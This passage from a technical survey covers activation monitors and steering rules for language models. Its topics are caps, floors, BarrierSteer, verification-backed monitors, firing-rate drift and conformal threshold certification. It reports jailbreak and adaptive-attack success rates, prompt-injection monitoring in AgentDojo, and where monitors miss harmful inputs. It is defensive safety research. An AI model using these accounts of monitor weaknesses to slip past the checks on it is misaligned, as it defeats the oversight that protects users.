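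For caps, the bound is often too loose to be useful. Even a correction of 0.01 to a single token counts as a firing, and in the earlier example of a cap that fires on 1% of tokens, φ is about 0.99. A bound that high allows almost any change in the output, although the actual change may be slight.

The inequality limits a rule's benefit as well as its damage. A rule that fires on 1% of a population can't reduce harm in that population by more than one percentage point. Cutting a harm rate of 65% by 60% lowers it by 39 percentage points, so the rule must fire in at least 39% of the conversations in that population. Across the jailbreak success rates that Lu and colleagues measured, the minimum firing rate for the same cut ranges from 39% to 53%. To get large benefits under attack and little interference elsewhere, a developer needs a score that separates attacks from ordinary traffic.

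### Proving properties of the layers after the rule

To find out what an edit does after the rule fires, one has to analyse the layers above the edit. Formal verification does this by proving which outputs are possible across all activations in a given set. Much of the work combining such proofs with activation monitors is on image networks for cars.

Monitors in this literature record the activations from training data and warn about any outside that record. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons in a late layer were on or off for each correctly classified training image. Their monitor warns when a pattern differs from every recorded pattern for the predicted class in more than a set number of neurons. On a handwritten-digit network, with a tolerance of two neurons, it warned about 0.6% of validation images. The network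 had misclassified about 32% of those, compared with 1.19% of all images. For any input, a warning means that no recorded pattern for the predicted class was within the tolerance. The 0.6% rate carries over to deployment only if there is no distribution shift, as the paper notes.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, replaced the on-off patterns with boxes, which store the smallest and largest value of each neuron. An activation outside the box must differ from every recorded one, but an activation inside it may still combine values in a way that never occurred in training, so the absence of a warning doesn't show that the input is familiar. They point out that a threshold on a classifier's confidence is a box with a limit in only one dimension. A threshold on a probe's score is the same kind of box in a rotated coordinate system.

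One of these monitors limits false warnings with a guarantee that needs no statistics. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) computed how far each neuron's value could move if every pixel of a training image changed by up to a fixed amount Δ, and widened the record by that much. The monitor then can't warn about any image within Δ of a training image. In a test on a laboratory race track, this reduced false warnings from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected unusual scenes about as often. But the guarantee covers only images close to the recorded ones, and it's less clear what a small change would be for text, where the smallest edit replaces a whole token.

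#### The assume-guarantee argument

A monitor can supply the missing assumption in a proof. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, set out the argument for a network that turns camera images into driving instructions:

1. Run the network on the training data and record a set S that contains all the activations at one late layer.
2. Prove that no activation in S can lead the remaining layers to a forbidden output.
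3. In operation, check whether each activation lies in S, and warn if it doesn't.

If there is no warning, the forbidden output is impossible. The proof starts from the recorded activations, so it doesn't need to cover the earlier layers or the millions of pixels in the image.

A toy network with two monitored neurons shows how the second step works. Suppose that a stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 on the training data, and b between 0 and 0.5. The remaining layers compute

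y = 2·max(0, a + b) + max(0, a − b),

and an output above 3 is forbidden. The sum a + b lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so the first term is at most 2.2. The difference a − b lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so the second term is at most 0.6. Hence y can't exceed 2.8, and the network is safe for every pair of values in the box.

If the limit were 2.5, interval arithmetic would fail to prove the network safe, even though it is. The first term is largest when b = 0.5 and the second when b = 0, so they can't both reach their maximum, and the true maximum of y is 2.3. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both terms depend on b. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem with their real network and sometimes also recorded the difference between neighbouring neurons. If a − b had never exceeded 0.3 on the training data, the second term would be at most 0.3, and y at most 2.5. The monitor would then also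 have to check the difference in operation.

A clamp can replace the monitor in this argument. If the clamp forces a and b into their intervals instead of checking whether they are there, every activation lies in S after the edit, and the conclusion about y holds for every input. But the clamp must limit every neuron that matters for the output. A cap that only keeps a at or below 0.6 does not limit b, so y has no upper limit.

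#### How far such proofs reach

Cheng and colleagues proved that the driving network from Audi could not suggest steering far to the left when the road bends right, as long as the monitor raised no warning. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead in that situation, and they suspect that the network itself was the cause.

Even the successful proof depends on data. No formula over pixels defines "the road bends to the right", so the proof relies on a small classifier, trained on late-layer activations, and covers only the images that this classifier recognises as right bends. If the classifier misses a bend in a share γ of all inputs, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, and γ can change if the distribution of inputs changes. For some properties, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier did hardly better than chance, probably because the late layers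 no longer carried that information.

Scale is the other limit. On-off monitors could handle only about 200 neurons in practice, and when Henzinger and colleagues tried one on a layer of 84 neurons, it ran out of memory at 8 GB. Their boxes took only 2 seconds to check 10,000 images. The figures are several years old, and better hardware and software will have raised the limits. The exact proof methods used on Audi's network rely on its late layers being piecewise linear, whereas attention in language models multiplies activations by one another. Lu and colleagues' floor in Qwen still leaves about ten such layers to analyse, each thousands of entries wide. The proof also needs a forbidden output defined by a few linear inequalities. This is possible for a steering angle, and perhaps for the probability of a single token, but nobody has such a definition for a harmful answer several hundred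 tokens long.

Proofs can also cover the system around a network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave the network out of the analysis and compute the weakest condition on its outputs that keeps the whole system safe. They demonstrate this on an aircraft case study and propose using the condition as a monitor. For an AI agent, the corresponding condition would concern its actions, such as which files it may delete, and a developer could check it without access to activations.

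If unreliable monitors check a proof's several assumptions, the absence of an alarm is only evidence that the proof applies. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines the monitors' confidence levels into one level for the whole guarantee. That level is still a probability, and it is only as good as the data behind the monitors.

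### BarrierSteer

*BarrierSteer: LLM Safety via Learning Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the flat boundary of a cap with a learned, curved one, and its guarantee comes from control theory. A barrier function B assigns a number to each activation h, and the activations with B(h) ≥ 0 form the safe set. In control theory, a controller keeps a robot or vehicle inside such a set by limiting how fast B may fall as the robot or vehicle approaches the boundary.

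Tran and colleagues treat the activations of successive tokens as the path of a moving system. Let h be the activation for the current token and k the one for the previous token, so that the system has just moved by h − k. If h violates a barrier, BarrierSteer looks for the movement u closest to h − k that satisfies

∇B(h) · u + λB(h) ≥ 0,

and replaces h with h′ = k + u. Here ∇B is the gradient, the direction in which B rises fastest, and λ sets the strength of the correction (the paper writes α). With a single barrier there is an explicit formula for u, which takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on a small model.

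Suppose the barrier is flat, B(h) = t − v · h, and two successive tokens both have projection t + 2. With λ = 1, the corrected projection is t, the same as with a cap. With λ = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, the corrected projection is t + 1.98.

#### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem guarantees that if an activation is in the safe set, the corrected activation is too. If the activation is outside, the correction multiplies the violation −B by at most e^(−λ). With λ = 0.01, this guarantees a reduction of only about 1% per step, and Tran and colleagues say that one step may not reach the safe set. A cap is a simpler rule, but its guarantee is stronger on this point because it brings the capped value into its range immediately.

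The theorem assumes that the barrier B is smooth, which its construction ensures, and that the difference between two successive activations is a good local model of how the activation moves. The second assumption is harder to accept, because neighbouring tokens can be very different words. The proof also follows B from the current activation h, whereas the algorithm steps from the previous activation k. The two agree only to the extent that B is nearly flat between h and k.

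The theorem doesn't ensure that the learned safe set contains only safe activations. Tran and colleagues train the barriers on layer 20 activations from responses that an automated classifier has labelled safe or unsafe. Every token in an unsafe response gets the unsafe label, even the harmless ones. They acknowledge that finite data can't certify every activation, and that later layers can produce unsafe text from an activation inside the learned set. They therefore claim no worst-case guarantee for the text.

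There is a further difficulty when BarrierSteer combines several barriers. It merges them into one smooth function,

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb_K(h))),

which never exceeds the smallest of the K barriers, so B(h) ≥ 0 implies that all of them are satisfied. But B can lie below the smallest barrier by as much as ln K/κ. For the four barriers and κ = 100 of the main experiments, this gap is at most 0.014. Another experiment combines 14 barriers with κ = 0.01, and the gap can then reach 264. For B to be non-negative, the 14 barriers must average at least 264, although their training only requires them to be non-negative on safe activations. The set that the theorem protects may then exclude nearly all ordinary safe activations.

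That experiment still produced one of the best results in the paper. Each barrier came from a different category of harm, and the merged version reduced harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9%. The large negative values of B make each correction very strong, which could explain the result without the theorem. The share of harmful answers was 10.6% when only the two most violated barriers were enforced, and 1.8% when all 14 were enforced exactly. One would expect this difference if correcting some constraints leaves others violated, as with the two caps.

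#### Results

For the main experiments, Tran and colleagues trained on 320 harmful behaviours and tested on 80 others, using the same nine attack methods for both. They also tested an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model and was not used in training. Each table cell gives the rate without BarrierSteer, then the rate with it.

| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K solved |
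|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The theorem applies to both known and adaptive attacks, but their success rates differ. On Gemma, the known attacks never succeeded, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time (with a standard deviation of 23 points between training runs). Presumably the adaptive attack finds activations that the barrier wrongly classifies as safe, or safe-looking activations that the later layers turn into harmful text. On Qwen, strengthening the correction by raising λ from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless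 prompts and its MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%.

Qwen's score on GSM8K fell by half with BarrierSteer, although Tran and colleagues describe the method as preserving the models' abilities. If the steering caused the drop, the non-interference bound implies that it fired on at least 12% of these mathematics problems. There is some reason to doubt that the steering was the cause, because the score was also 13% at λ = 0.001, and three other steering methods that edit the same layer scored between 12% and 13%. The cause may be something these evaluations had in common.

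The most informative comparison is between BarrierSteer and two gates on Gemma. Both gates used BarrierSteer's learned barrier to decide when to act, but the first then added a fixed vector and the second removed the component along a fixed direction. All three rules leave the model unchanged until the barrier first signals a violation, and the model always picked its most probable token, so they first fired at the same point in the same responses. BarrierSteer left no harmful answers on this test, so none of the responses where the barrier never fired were harmful, and the miss rate was zero for all three rules. Yet 18.2% of answers were harmful with the first gate and 12.5% with the second, compared with 19.5% without any rule. If neither gate made harmless answers harmful, their residual rates q were about 93% and 64%, while BarrierSteer's was zero.

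## How the firing rate depends on the inputs

The non-interference bound limits a rule's effect on the output by how often the rule fires, and that depends on the inputs as much as on the rule. For a rule that fires when its score S exceeds t, the firing rate under a distribution D is

r = P(S > t), for units from D.

For a floor, the inequality is reversed. The false firing rate and the miss rate depend on D in the same way, since each is a rate over part of D.

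If a rule ignores the activations, its firing rate doesn't depend on the inputs. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that adds a steering vector at each token with a fixed probability p. Its firing rate is p for any prompts, which is known without calibration data. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens at random gave over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. But the rate is the same for harmful and harmless tokens, so lowering the false-firing rate raises the miss rate by the same number of percentage points. A threshold rule can do better only because its firing rate differs between inputs.

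### A shift in the scores

Suppose the calibration scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 99th-percentile threshold is then 2.33. The table shows how often the rule fires after three changes in the scores, with a looser and a stricter threshold for comparison.

| Threshold | Calibration | Mean up by 0.5 | Mean up by 1 | Spread up by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
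| 90th percentile | 10% | 22% | 39% | 20% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

A shift of half a standard deviation leaves the old and new bell curves sharing 80% of their area, but it more than triples the firing rate at the 99th percentile. A rule with a high threshold fires only on extreme scores, and a shift changes their frequency by a much larger factor than that of ordinary scores. If the mean rises by δ, a score of s becomes e^(δs − δ²/2) times as common. For δ = 0.5, this factor, called the density ratio, is 0.88 at the old mean and 2.8 at the threshold, and it keeps growing above the threshold.

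A stricter threshold makes the relative change in the firing rate larger and the absolute change smaller. At the 99.9th percentile, the same shift multiplies the rate by almost five but adds only 0.4 percentage points. A team that reviews every firing by hand would have almost five times as many to review, while users would mostly notice the small absolute increase.

Scores can also fall. If the mean drops by half a standard deviation, the rule fires on 0.24% of units instead of 1%, and it misses more harmful units if their scores have dropped too.

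The average score is a poor predictor of the firing rate. In the last column of the table, a wider spread of scores raises the rate sixfold at the 99th-percentile threshold, even though the average stays the same.

These figures hold only for a normal distribution. If the upper tail fell off exponentially instead, with the same standard deviation, a shift of 0.5 would multiply the rate by 1.65 at any high threshold. To predict the new firing rate, a developer therefore needs to know the shape of the tail as well as how far the mean has moved, and a calibration sample has the fewest points in the tail.

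### A change in the mix of topics

The overall firing rate can also change when the rule treats every topic exactly as before. Here is an invented example:

| Topic | Firing rate | Share of calibration | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.2% | 70% | 40% |
| Writing | 0.5% | 28% | 30% |
| Personal problems | 12% | 2% | 30% |

The overall firing rate is the average of the rates for each topic, weighted by the topic's share of inputs. At calibration it is 0.14 + 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.52%, and in deployment it is 0.08 + 0.15 + 3.6 = 3.8%.

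Someone who knew the firing rate for each of the three topics could predict the second figure from the first, but the sample may not contain enough data to estimate those rates well. Of 1,000 calibration units, only 20 would concern personal problems. If the rule fired on two of them, the 95% confidence interval for that topic's rate would run from about 1% to 32%. Because the topic that matters most after the change has the least data, it makes sense to oversample rare topics and reweight the results.

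Kramár and colleagues measured such differences in their cyber-attack probes. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts (attacks and ordinary requests unrelated to coding) and then counted false firings on four kinds of harmless input. The probes differ in how they combine information from the tokens of a prompt.

| Probe | Short coding prompts | Very long coding prompts | Short cybersecurity questions | Cybersecurity conversations |
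|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 8.20% |
| Weighted average over tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.07% | 3.28% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
| Highest values at single tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 6.04% | 9.84% |

The third probe, which was selected for further experiments, fired on harmless cybersecurity questions almost ten times as often as on short coding prompts. This is as expected, because experts chose those questions for their resemblance to attacks, such as a request to explain how a historical breach worked. A firm whose customers are security teams would therefore see a very different false firing rate from a firm with a general audience. The figures for conversations are rough. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of 61 conversations, and 7 firings out of 61 are compatible with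 a true rate from about 5% to 22%.

Gao found a similar concentration in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which attackers hide text in a tool's output to hijack an agent. One monitor, which used the visible text and no activations, had a false firing rate of 2.67% overall and 14.29% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. Both rates come from the same two false firings, so they illustrate the problem but are imprecise.

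### Drift within a conversation

The score can also change during a conversation. Lu and colleagues studied this for the Assistant Axis, the direction their floor uses, in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each domain, they wrote five user backgrounds, had a language model produce 20 topics per background, and ran the resulting 100 conversations for up to 15 turns. Another language model played the user, and the model under test had no special instructions. At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the response tokens and over the conversations, then projected the average onto the axis.

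In coding and writing conversations, the projection drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. It fell much lower in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, although none was a deliberate jailbreak. All three models tested showed this pattern with each of three models playing the user.

A floor fires on low projections, so it probably fires more often in the latter two domains than in coding. Lu and colleagues report average projections but not firing rates, so the size of the difference is unknown. A low average makes frequent firing likely, but the rate also depends on how widely the projections vary around that average. They set the floor's threshold using answers to single questions, so the calibration data contained no later turns in which drift could appear.

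Lu and colleagues also tested how well the user's latest message predicts the projection of the response. They fitted a linear regression to embeddings of 15,000 messages. The regression explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in the projection, but only 10% of the variance in its change from the previous response. They conclude that the projection depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous value.

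That conclusion may be too strong. The regression pooled four domains with different average projections, and the domain is usually clear from the message. Part of the high R² could therefore come from distinguishing domains such as therapy and coding, which would also explain why the messages predict changes within a conversation so poorly. Under either reading, what users talk about largely determines the score and therefore affects the firing rate.

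In some of the messages that lowered the projection, users pressed the model to reflect on its own nature or disclosed emotional distress. In others, they made harmless requests for a particular authorial voice, such as asking the model to make a text rougher and more ironic. A floor might therefore fire often when novelists use the model. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical instructions kept the projection high. After a jailbreak had made Qwen play a broker of insider information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought the projection back to its usual range.

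The main weakness of this experiment is that its users were simulated. A person read every transcript to check that it seemed natural, and using three different models as users reduces the risk that the result is due to one model's behavior. Still, Lu and colleagues say that a study with human users would help confirm the drift.

### From tokens to conversations

A firing rate per token says little about the rate per conversation unless one also knows how long conversations are and how the firings cluster. Gao's figure of 40% for ten independent checks, at a rate of 5% each, is one case of the formula for n independent checks with rate p:

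P(at least one firing) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each check has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the others, the alarm interrupts 22.6% of tasks with five checks and 64.2% of tasks with 20. So if deployment tasks are four times as long as calibration tasks, the share interrupted can nearly triple while the rate per check stays at 5%.

Gao's range of 5% to 50% does not assume independence. The lower end is p, when the firings in a task always coincide, and the upper end is np, when no task has more than one firing.

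Firings on real inputs probably cluster, because a conversation tends to stay on one topic. Suppose each conversation in the invented mix has ten responses on a single topic, and firings are independent given the topic. The rule then fires at least once in 4.2% of conversations at calibration and 24% in deployment. Applying the formula to the overall rates of 0.52% and 3.8% gives 5.1% and 32% instead. Treating all firings as independent therefore overstates both rates, but gives roughly the right size of increase.

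A developer can avoid the conversion by measuring the rate in the unit that matters, but the right unit depends on the system. In the AgentDojo test, Gao counted ten attempts at the same task as one unit. That suits a system that tries each task up to ten times, but it would overstate interruptions for a system that tries each task once.

Length alone can sharply raise the false firing rate. Kramár and colleagues took harmless coding requests from the same set as their short prompts and added whole code repositories, which brought the average length to more than 900,000 tokens. The false firing rate of the last probe in their table rose from 1.12% to 82.14%. This probe takes the highest value that each of its 20 scoring directions reaches at any token and adds these values up. A maximum can't fall as a prompt gets longer, and each extra token is another chance for it to rise. A rule that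 checked 900,000 independent tokens would reach a rate that high if it fired on just two tokens per million.

By contrast, the false firing rate of the plain average halved on long prompts, because a few high-scoring tokens hardly affect an average over 900,000. For the same reason, that probe missed 99% of the attacks placed in long prompts. The selected probe, which takes the highest average over any short window, had a false firing rate of 1.23% on long prompts and missed 3% of the attacks. Its firing rate depends less on length than that of a probe that takes the maximum over single tokens, and the short window keeps the surrounding code from diluting the attack's score.

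### How common harm is

The share of firings that are correct depends on π, the share of harmful units, as the example with 100 harmful requests in 10,000 showed. With m and f again for the miss rate and the false firing rate, it is

π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f).

If a rule fires on 64% of harmful units and 1% of harmless ones, and 0.1% of units are harmful, then 100,000 units produce 64 correct firings and 999 false ones, so only 6% of firings are correct. If 1% of units are harmful, the same rule produces 640 correct firings and 990 false ones, and the share of correct firings rises to 39%.

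The total firing rate changes much less, from 1.06% in the first case to 1.63% in the second, even though harm is ten times as common. A false firing rate of 1.57% would produce the same rise with no extra harm, and in the bell-curve example that takes a shift of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. So a developer who sees the firing rate go up can't tell whether harm has become more common or the harmless inputs have changed unless someone examines a sample of the firings.

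The figures of 64% and 1% are close to those of a real monitor. Gao's combined monitor for high-stakes prompts missed 36% of them and fired on 0.66% of the other prompts, well below its limit of 5%. But the 0.66% seems to come from only 2 firings on about 300 prompts, so the true rate could be roughly 0.1% to 2.4%. When harm is rare, this small uncertainty in the false firing rate makes the share of correct firings very uncertain. If 0.1% of units were high-stakes, that share could be as low as 3% or as high as 45%.

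The choice of threshold can also build in assumptions about how common harm is. Kramár and colleagues gave the false firing rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates, the relative weight of a single error depends on π. A missed attack counts as much as 100 false firings if one request in 1,000 is an attack, but only as much as ten if one in 100 is. A threshold that balances the two kinds of error well for one population can therefore be too strict or too lenient for another.

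### Feedback from the rule's own edits

Once a rule is running, its edits affect its later inputs. An edit changes the probabilities of the next token, and the token the model picks becomes part of the input for the rest of the response. If the rule reads and edits a single layer, one firing can affect later ones only through the text, because the edit itself reaches only the layers above. With floors at several layers, an edit at one layer also changes the scores at the layers above it, both for the same token and, through attention, for later tokens.

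The unmodified model's scores therefore give the right probability that a rule fires at least once, as the non-interference argument showed, but they can give the wrong number of firings. An alarm that halts the run can fire only once. Gao notes that rates computed from completed runs don't simulate such an alarm, because halting a run also prevents the retries that would have followed.

An invented example shows roughly how much edits can change the firing rate. Suppose a gate steers a token when its score for some wanted behaviour is below a threshold, and 30% of scores are below that threshold without steering. Suppose also that the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that steering a fraction r of tokens raises the average score by r. Each firing then makes later firings less likely, and the firing rate settles at about 23%, where r equals the share of a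 standard normal distribution below −0.52 − r. If steering instead lowered the average by the same amount, perhaps because it made the text strange, the rate would settle at about 48%.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, measured whether a gate keeps to an intended firing rate despite such feedback. They gave each gate a budget, the fraction of tokens that it should steer. One gate, CFP, fires when the projection onto the wanted direction falls below a threshold. Another, CLABS, steers each token with a probability that rises when the current projection, or a moving average of recent ones, is too low.

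The researchers tuned each gate on 100 prompts with the steering switched on, then measured the firing rate on 300 other prompts. They explain that gates tuned on the unsteered model would fire less than intended, as in the first case of the invented example. (They write that this is because each intervention lowers the alignment with the wanted behaviour. That would make the gates fire more, so they presumably mean that it lowers the misalignment.) The table gives the range over two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three goals: less toxicity, more fear and more sadness.

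| Budget | CFP | CLABS | Random gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9–11% | 9–11% | 9–12% |
| 30% | 29–31% | 28–31% | 28–32% |
| 50% | 48–51% | 48–52% | 48–53% |
| 70% | 68–72% | 68–71% | 67–73% |
| 90% | 88–92% | 87–91% | 86–94% |

CFP and CLABS stayed within three percentage points of the budget, so a developer can set a firing rate despite feedback if the tuning includes that feedback. Eshraghi and colleagues attribute the wide ranges in the column for the random gate, which comes from *A Coin Flip Per Token*, to the randomness of the draws. But 300 responses of up to 128 tokens contain as many as 38,400 draws, and over that many draws a gate with a 90% chance of firing should almost always land within half a point of 90%. Unless the responses were extremely short, something else must have varied, possibly the way of counting tokens. Without an explanation, it is hard to say how precise the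 other columns are.

Feedback can make a gate alternate between firing too much and too little. CLABS comes with a stability theorem that gives conditions under which the average error in the score settles down. The theorem assumes that steering shifts the next token's score by a fixed amount on average and that the steering probability never reaches 0 or 1. The second assumption looks doubtful in the experiments, where the probability goes from 0 to 1 over slightly less than one standard deviation of the score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the probability is strictly between 0 and 1 for at most about 38% of tokens, and for the rest CLABS acts like an ordinary threshold rule. The theorem is also only about the score, so it doesn't limit the firing rate. If new inputs had lower scores before steering, CLABS would steer more often than its budget allows.

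The test could not reveal such an effect, because the tuning and test prompts were different samples from the same datasets, and each combination of model and goal had its own threshold. Eshraghi and colleagues also applied their steering to 200 general instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Most of these instructions have little in common with the toxic prompts used for the toxicity setting, but for these runs they report only the intended budgets, not the measured firing rates.

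## Certifying a threshold from test data

If deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, a developer can prove limits on how often a rule fires, though few systems meet this condition for long. The proofs require no knowledge of the model and hold even if the score is poor.

### Setting the threshold by rank

The percentile recipe described earlier sets t to the 990th of 1,000 harmless scores, so the rule fires on 1% of the sample. Its false firing rate in deployment will usually differ from 1%, because the threshold depends on which scores were sampled. The probability that it exceeds 1% is about 58%.

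To see why, sort the scores of m independent harmless units from highest to lowest and set the threshold at the r-th largest. Let t* be the value that exactly a share α of all harmless units exceed. The false firing rate is above α only if the chosen threshold lies below t*, which means that at most r − 1 of the sampled scores exceed t*. Each score exceeds t* with probability α, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and

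P(false firing rate > α) = P(Bin(m, α) ≤ r − 1).

The 990th of 1,000 scores is the 11th largest. With m = 1,000, r = 11 and α = 1%, the formula gives 58%.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) turns this calculation into a certificate. Neyman-Pearson classification minimizes one kind of error while keeping the other below a set limit. The developer chooses δ, an acceptable probability that the certificate is wrong, and takes the largest r for which the formula gives at most δ. Gao applies an equivalent form to activation monitors, in which the false firing rate follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution and the certified limit is that distribution's 1 − δ quantile.

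The table shows what this allows for a limit of 1% at 95% confidence.

| Harmless units | Firings allowed in the sample | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 4 (0.4%) | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 83 (0.83%) | 0.84% |

With a small sample, the developer must set the threshold well above the ideal one, so the rule misses more harmful units than necessary. A larger sample avoids most of these extra misses.

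The smallest usable sample puts the threshold at the highest harmless score, so r = 1. The probability of a wrong certificate is then (1 − α)^m, and requiring it to be at most δ gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, a limit of 5% takes 59 harmless units, a limit of 1% takes 299, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. With fewer units, no threshold taken from the sample has a certificate. (At 90% confidence a 5% limit takes 45 units, and at 95% confidence a 10% limit takes 29. Tong and colleagues print these two figures the wrong way round.)

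They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 scores, about half from harmless units (mean 0) and half from harmful ones (mean 2), all with standard deviation 1. The usual practice is to set the threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless sample exceeds it. This kept the true rate of harmless units above the threshold below 5% in only about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the sample, did no better. The certified threshold kept the true rate below 5% in at least 95% of the datasets. However, a certified threshold based on 500 harmless scores would miss about 43% of the harmful units here, compared with 36% for a threshold with a true rate of exactly 5%.

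#### What the certificate assumes

The certificate holds for any distribution of scores, even when units have the same score, as long as the rule then fires only on scores strictly above the threshold. But the developer has to fix the scoring method before looking at the calibration sample, and the units must be independent. Responses from the same conversation tend to be related, so sixty responses from six conversations are closer to six units than to sixty.

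For a rule that checks every token, the developer can score each conversation by its highest token score. The rule fires at least once in a conversation exactly when this maximum exceeds the threshold, so the developer can use the same formula to certify the fraction of conversations in which the rule fires.

Independent units can be scarce even in a large benchmark. Gao tested a monitor on ST-WebAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that use websites, and had only 23 independent harmless units for calibration. A 10% limit needs at least 29, so the procedure set no threshold. Without a threshold the monitor never fires, and Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting false firing rate of zero as a success.

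A valid limit on false firings also doesn't make a rule useful. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 used a threshold meant to limit false firings to 5%, and it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe action.

### Conformal risk control

The rank method applies to yes-or-no events. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) allows any bounded loss that never increases as the rule becomes more cautious. For a cap, the loss could be the share of a response's tokens whose unedited projection exceeds the threshold, since raising the threshold never increases that share.

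The procedure has three steps:

1. Define each unit's loss at every threshold t, with a maximum of B.
2. Compute the average loss R(t) over the n calibration units.
3. Add an imaginary unit with the maximum loss, and choose the lowest threshold for which (n·R(t) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next unit is then at most α. The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration units and the next unit doesn't change their joint distribution. If the next unit's losses were known, we could choose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 units is at most α. Since the next unit is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss at that threshold is at most α. The actual procedure uses the maximum possible loss in place of the next unit's unknown loss, so its threshold is at least as high, and a higher threshold can't increase the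 loss.

For false firings, the loss is 1 if the rule fires on a harmless unit and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 units and a limit of 1%, the rule may fire on 9 of them, compared with 4 under the rank certificate. The minimum sample size is also smaller, at 19 units for a limit of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

#### On average, or for the threshold in hand

Conformal risk control needs less data because it gives a weaker guarantee. It bounds the expected false firing rate, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation is taken over both the calibration data and the next unit. If many developers each drew a calibration sample and set a threshold this way, their average false firing rate would be at most 1%, but any one developer's rate could be higher.

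How far above follows from the Beta distribution. With 1,000 units and 9 firings, the true rate lies between 0.54% and 1.57% in nine cases out of ten, and it exceeds 1% in 46% of cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues' own experiments show the same kind of spread. They controlled the share of tumour pixels that an image model missed, with a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits were above the limit. (Some of this spread comes from measuring each result on only 781 images.)

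An average guarantee suits a developer who recalibrates often, since the high and low rates even out over time. A developer who calibrates once and uses the threshold for a year needs a high-probability guarantee.

### Value-filtered decoding

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) applies conformal risk control to a rule that reads activations and changes which tokens are chosen. After each token, a probe estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe. If a proposed token brings this estimate below a threshold c, the rule rejects it and draws others, up to 40 in total, until one passes. If none passes, the rule takes the token with the highest estimate.

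With a perfect probe, the false firing rate would have a limit that needs no calibration. Suppose a response to some prompt ends safely with probability p. The true probability of a safe ending changes as the response unfolds, but its expected value at the next token always equals its current value. A quantity with this property can't fall below c in more than a share (1 − p)/(1 − c) of responses. Of the responses where it does, less than a share c end safely. Dividing by p gives the rate among safe responses:

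P(the estimate ever falls below c, given a safe response) ≤ (c/(1 − c)) · ((1 − p)/p).

The limit is 4.8% for p = 0.9 and c = 0.3. Einbinder and colleagues prove the general version, which averages the last factor over prompts.

A real probe makes errors, so this limit can fail, and they calibrate c instead. They generate responses with the unmodified model, keep the safe ones, and record the lowest estimate in each. The rule would have intervened on a response exactly when its lowest estimate is below c. Their theorem states that if the safe calibration responses and a new safe response are exchangeable, the rule intervenes on the new one with probability at most α. The theorem holds for any probe, even one that outputs random numbers, but a bad probe leads to a lower threshold and a rule that prevents less harm.

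#### What the guarantee costs

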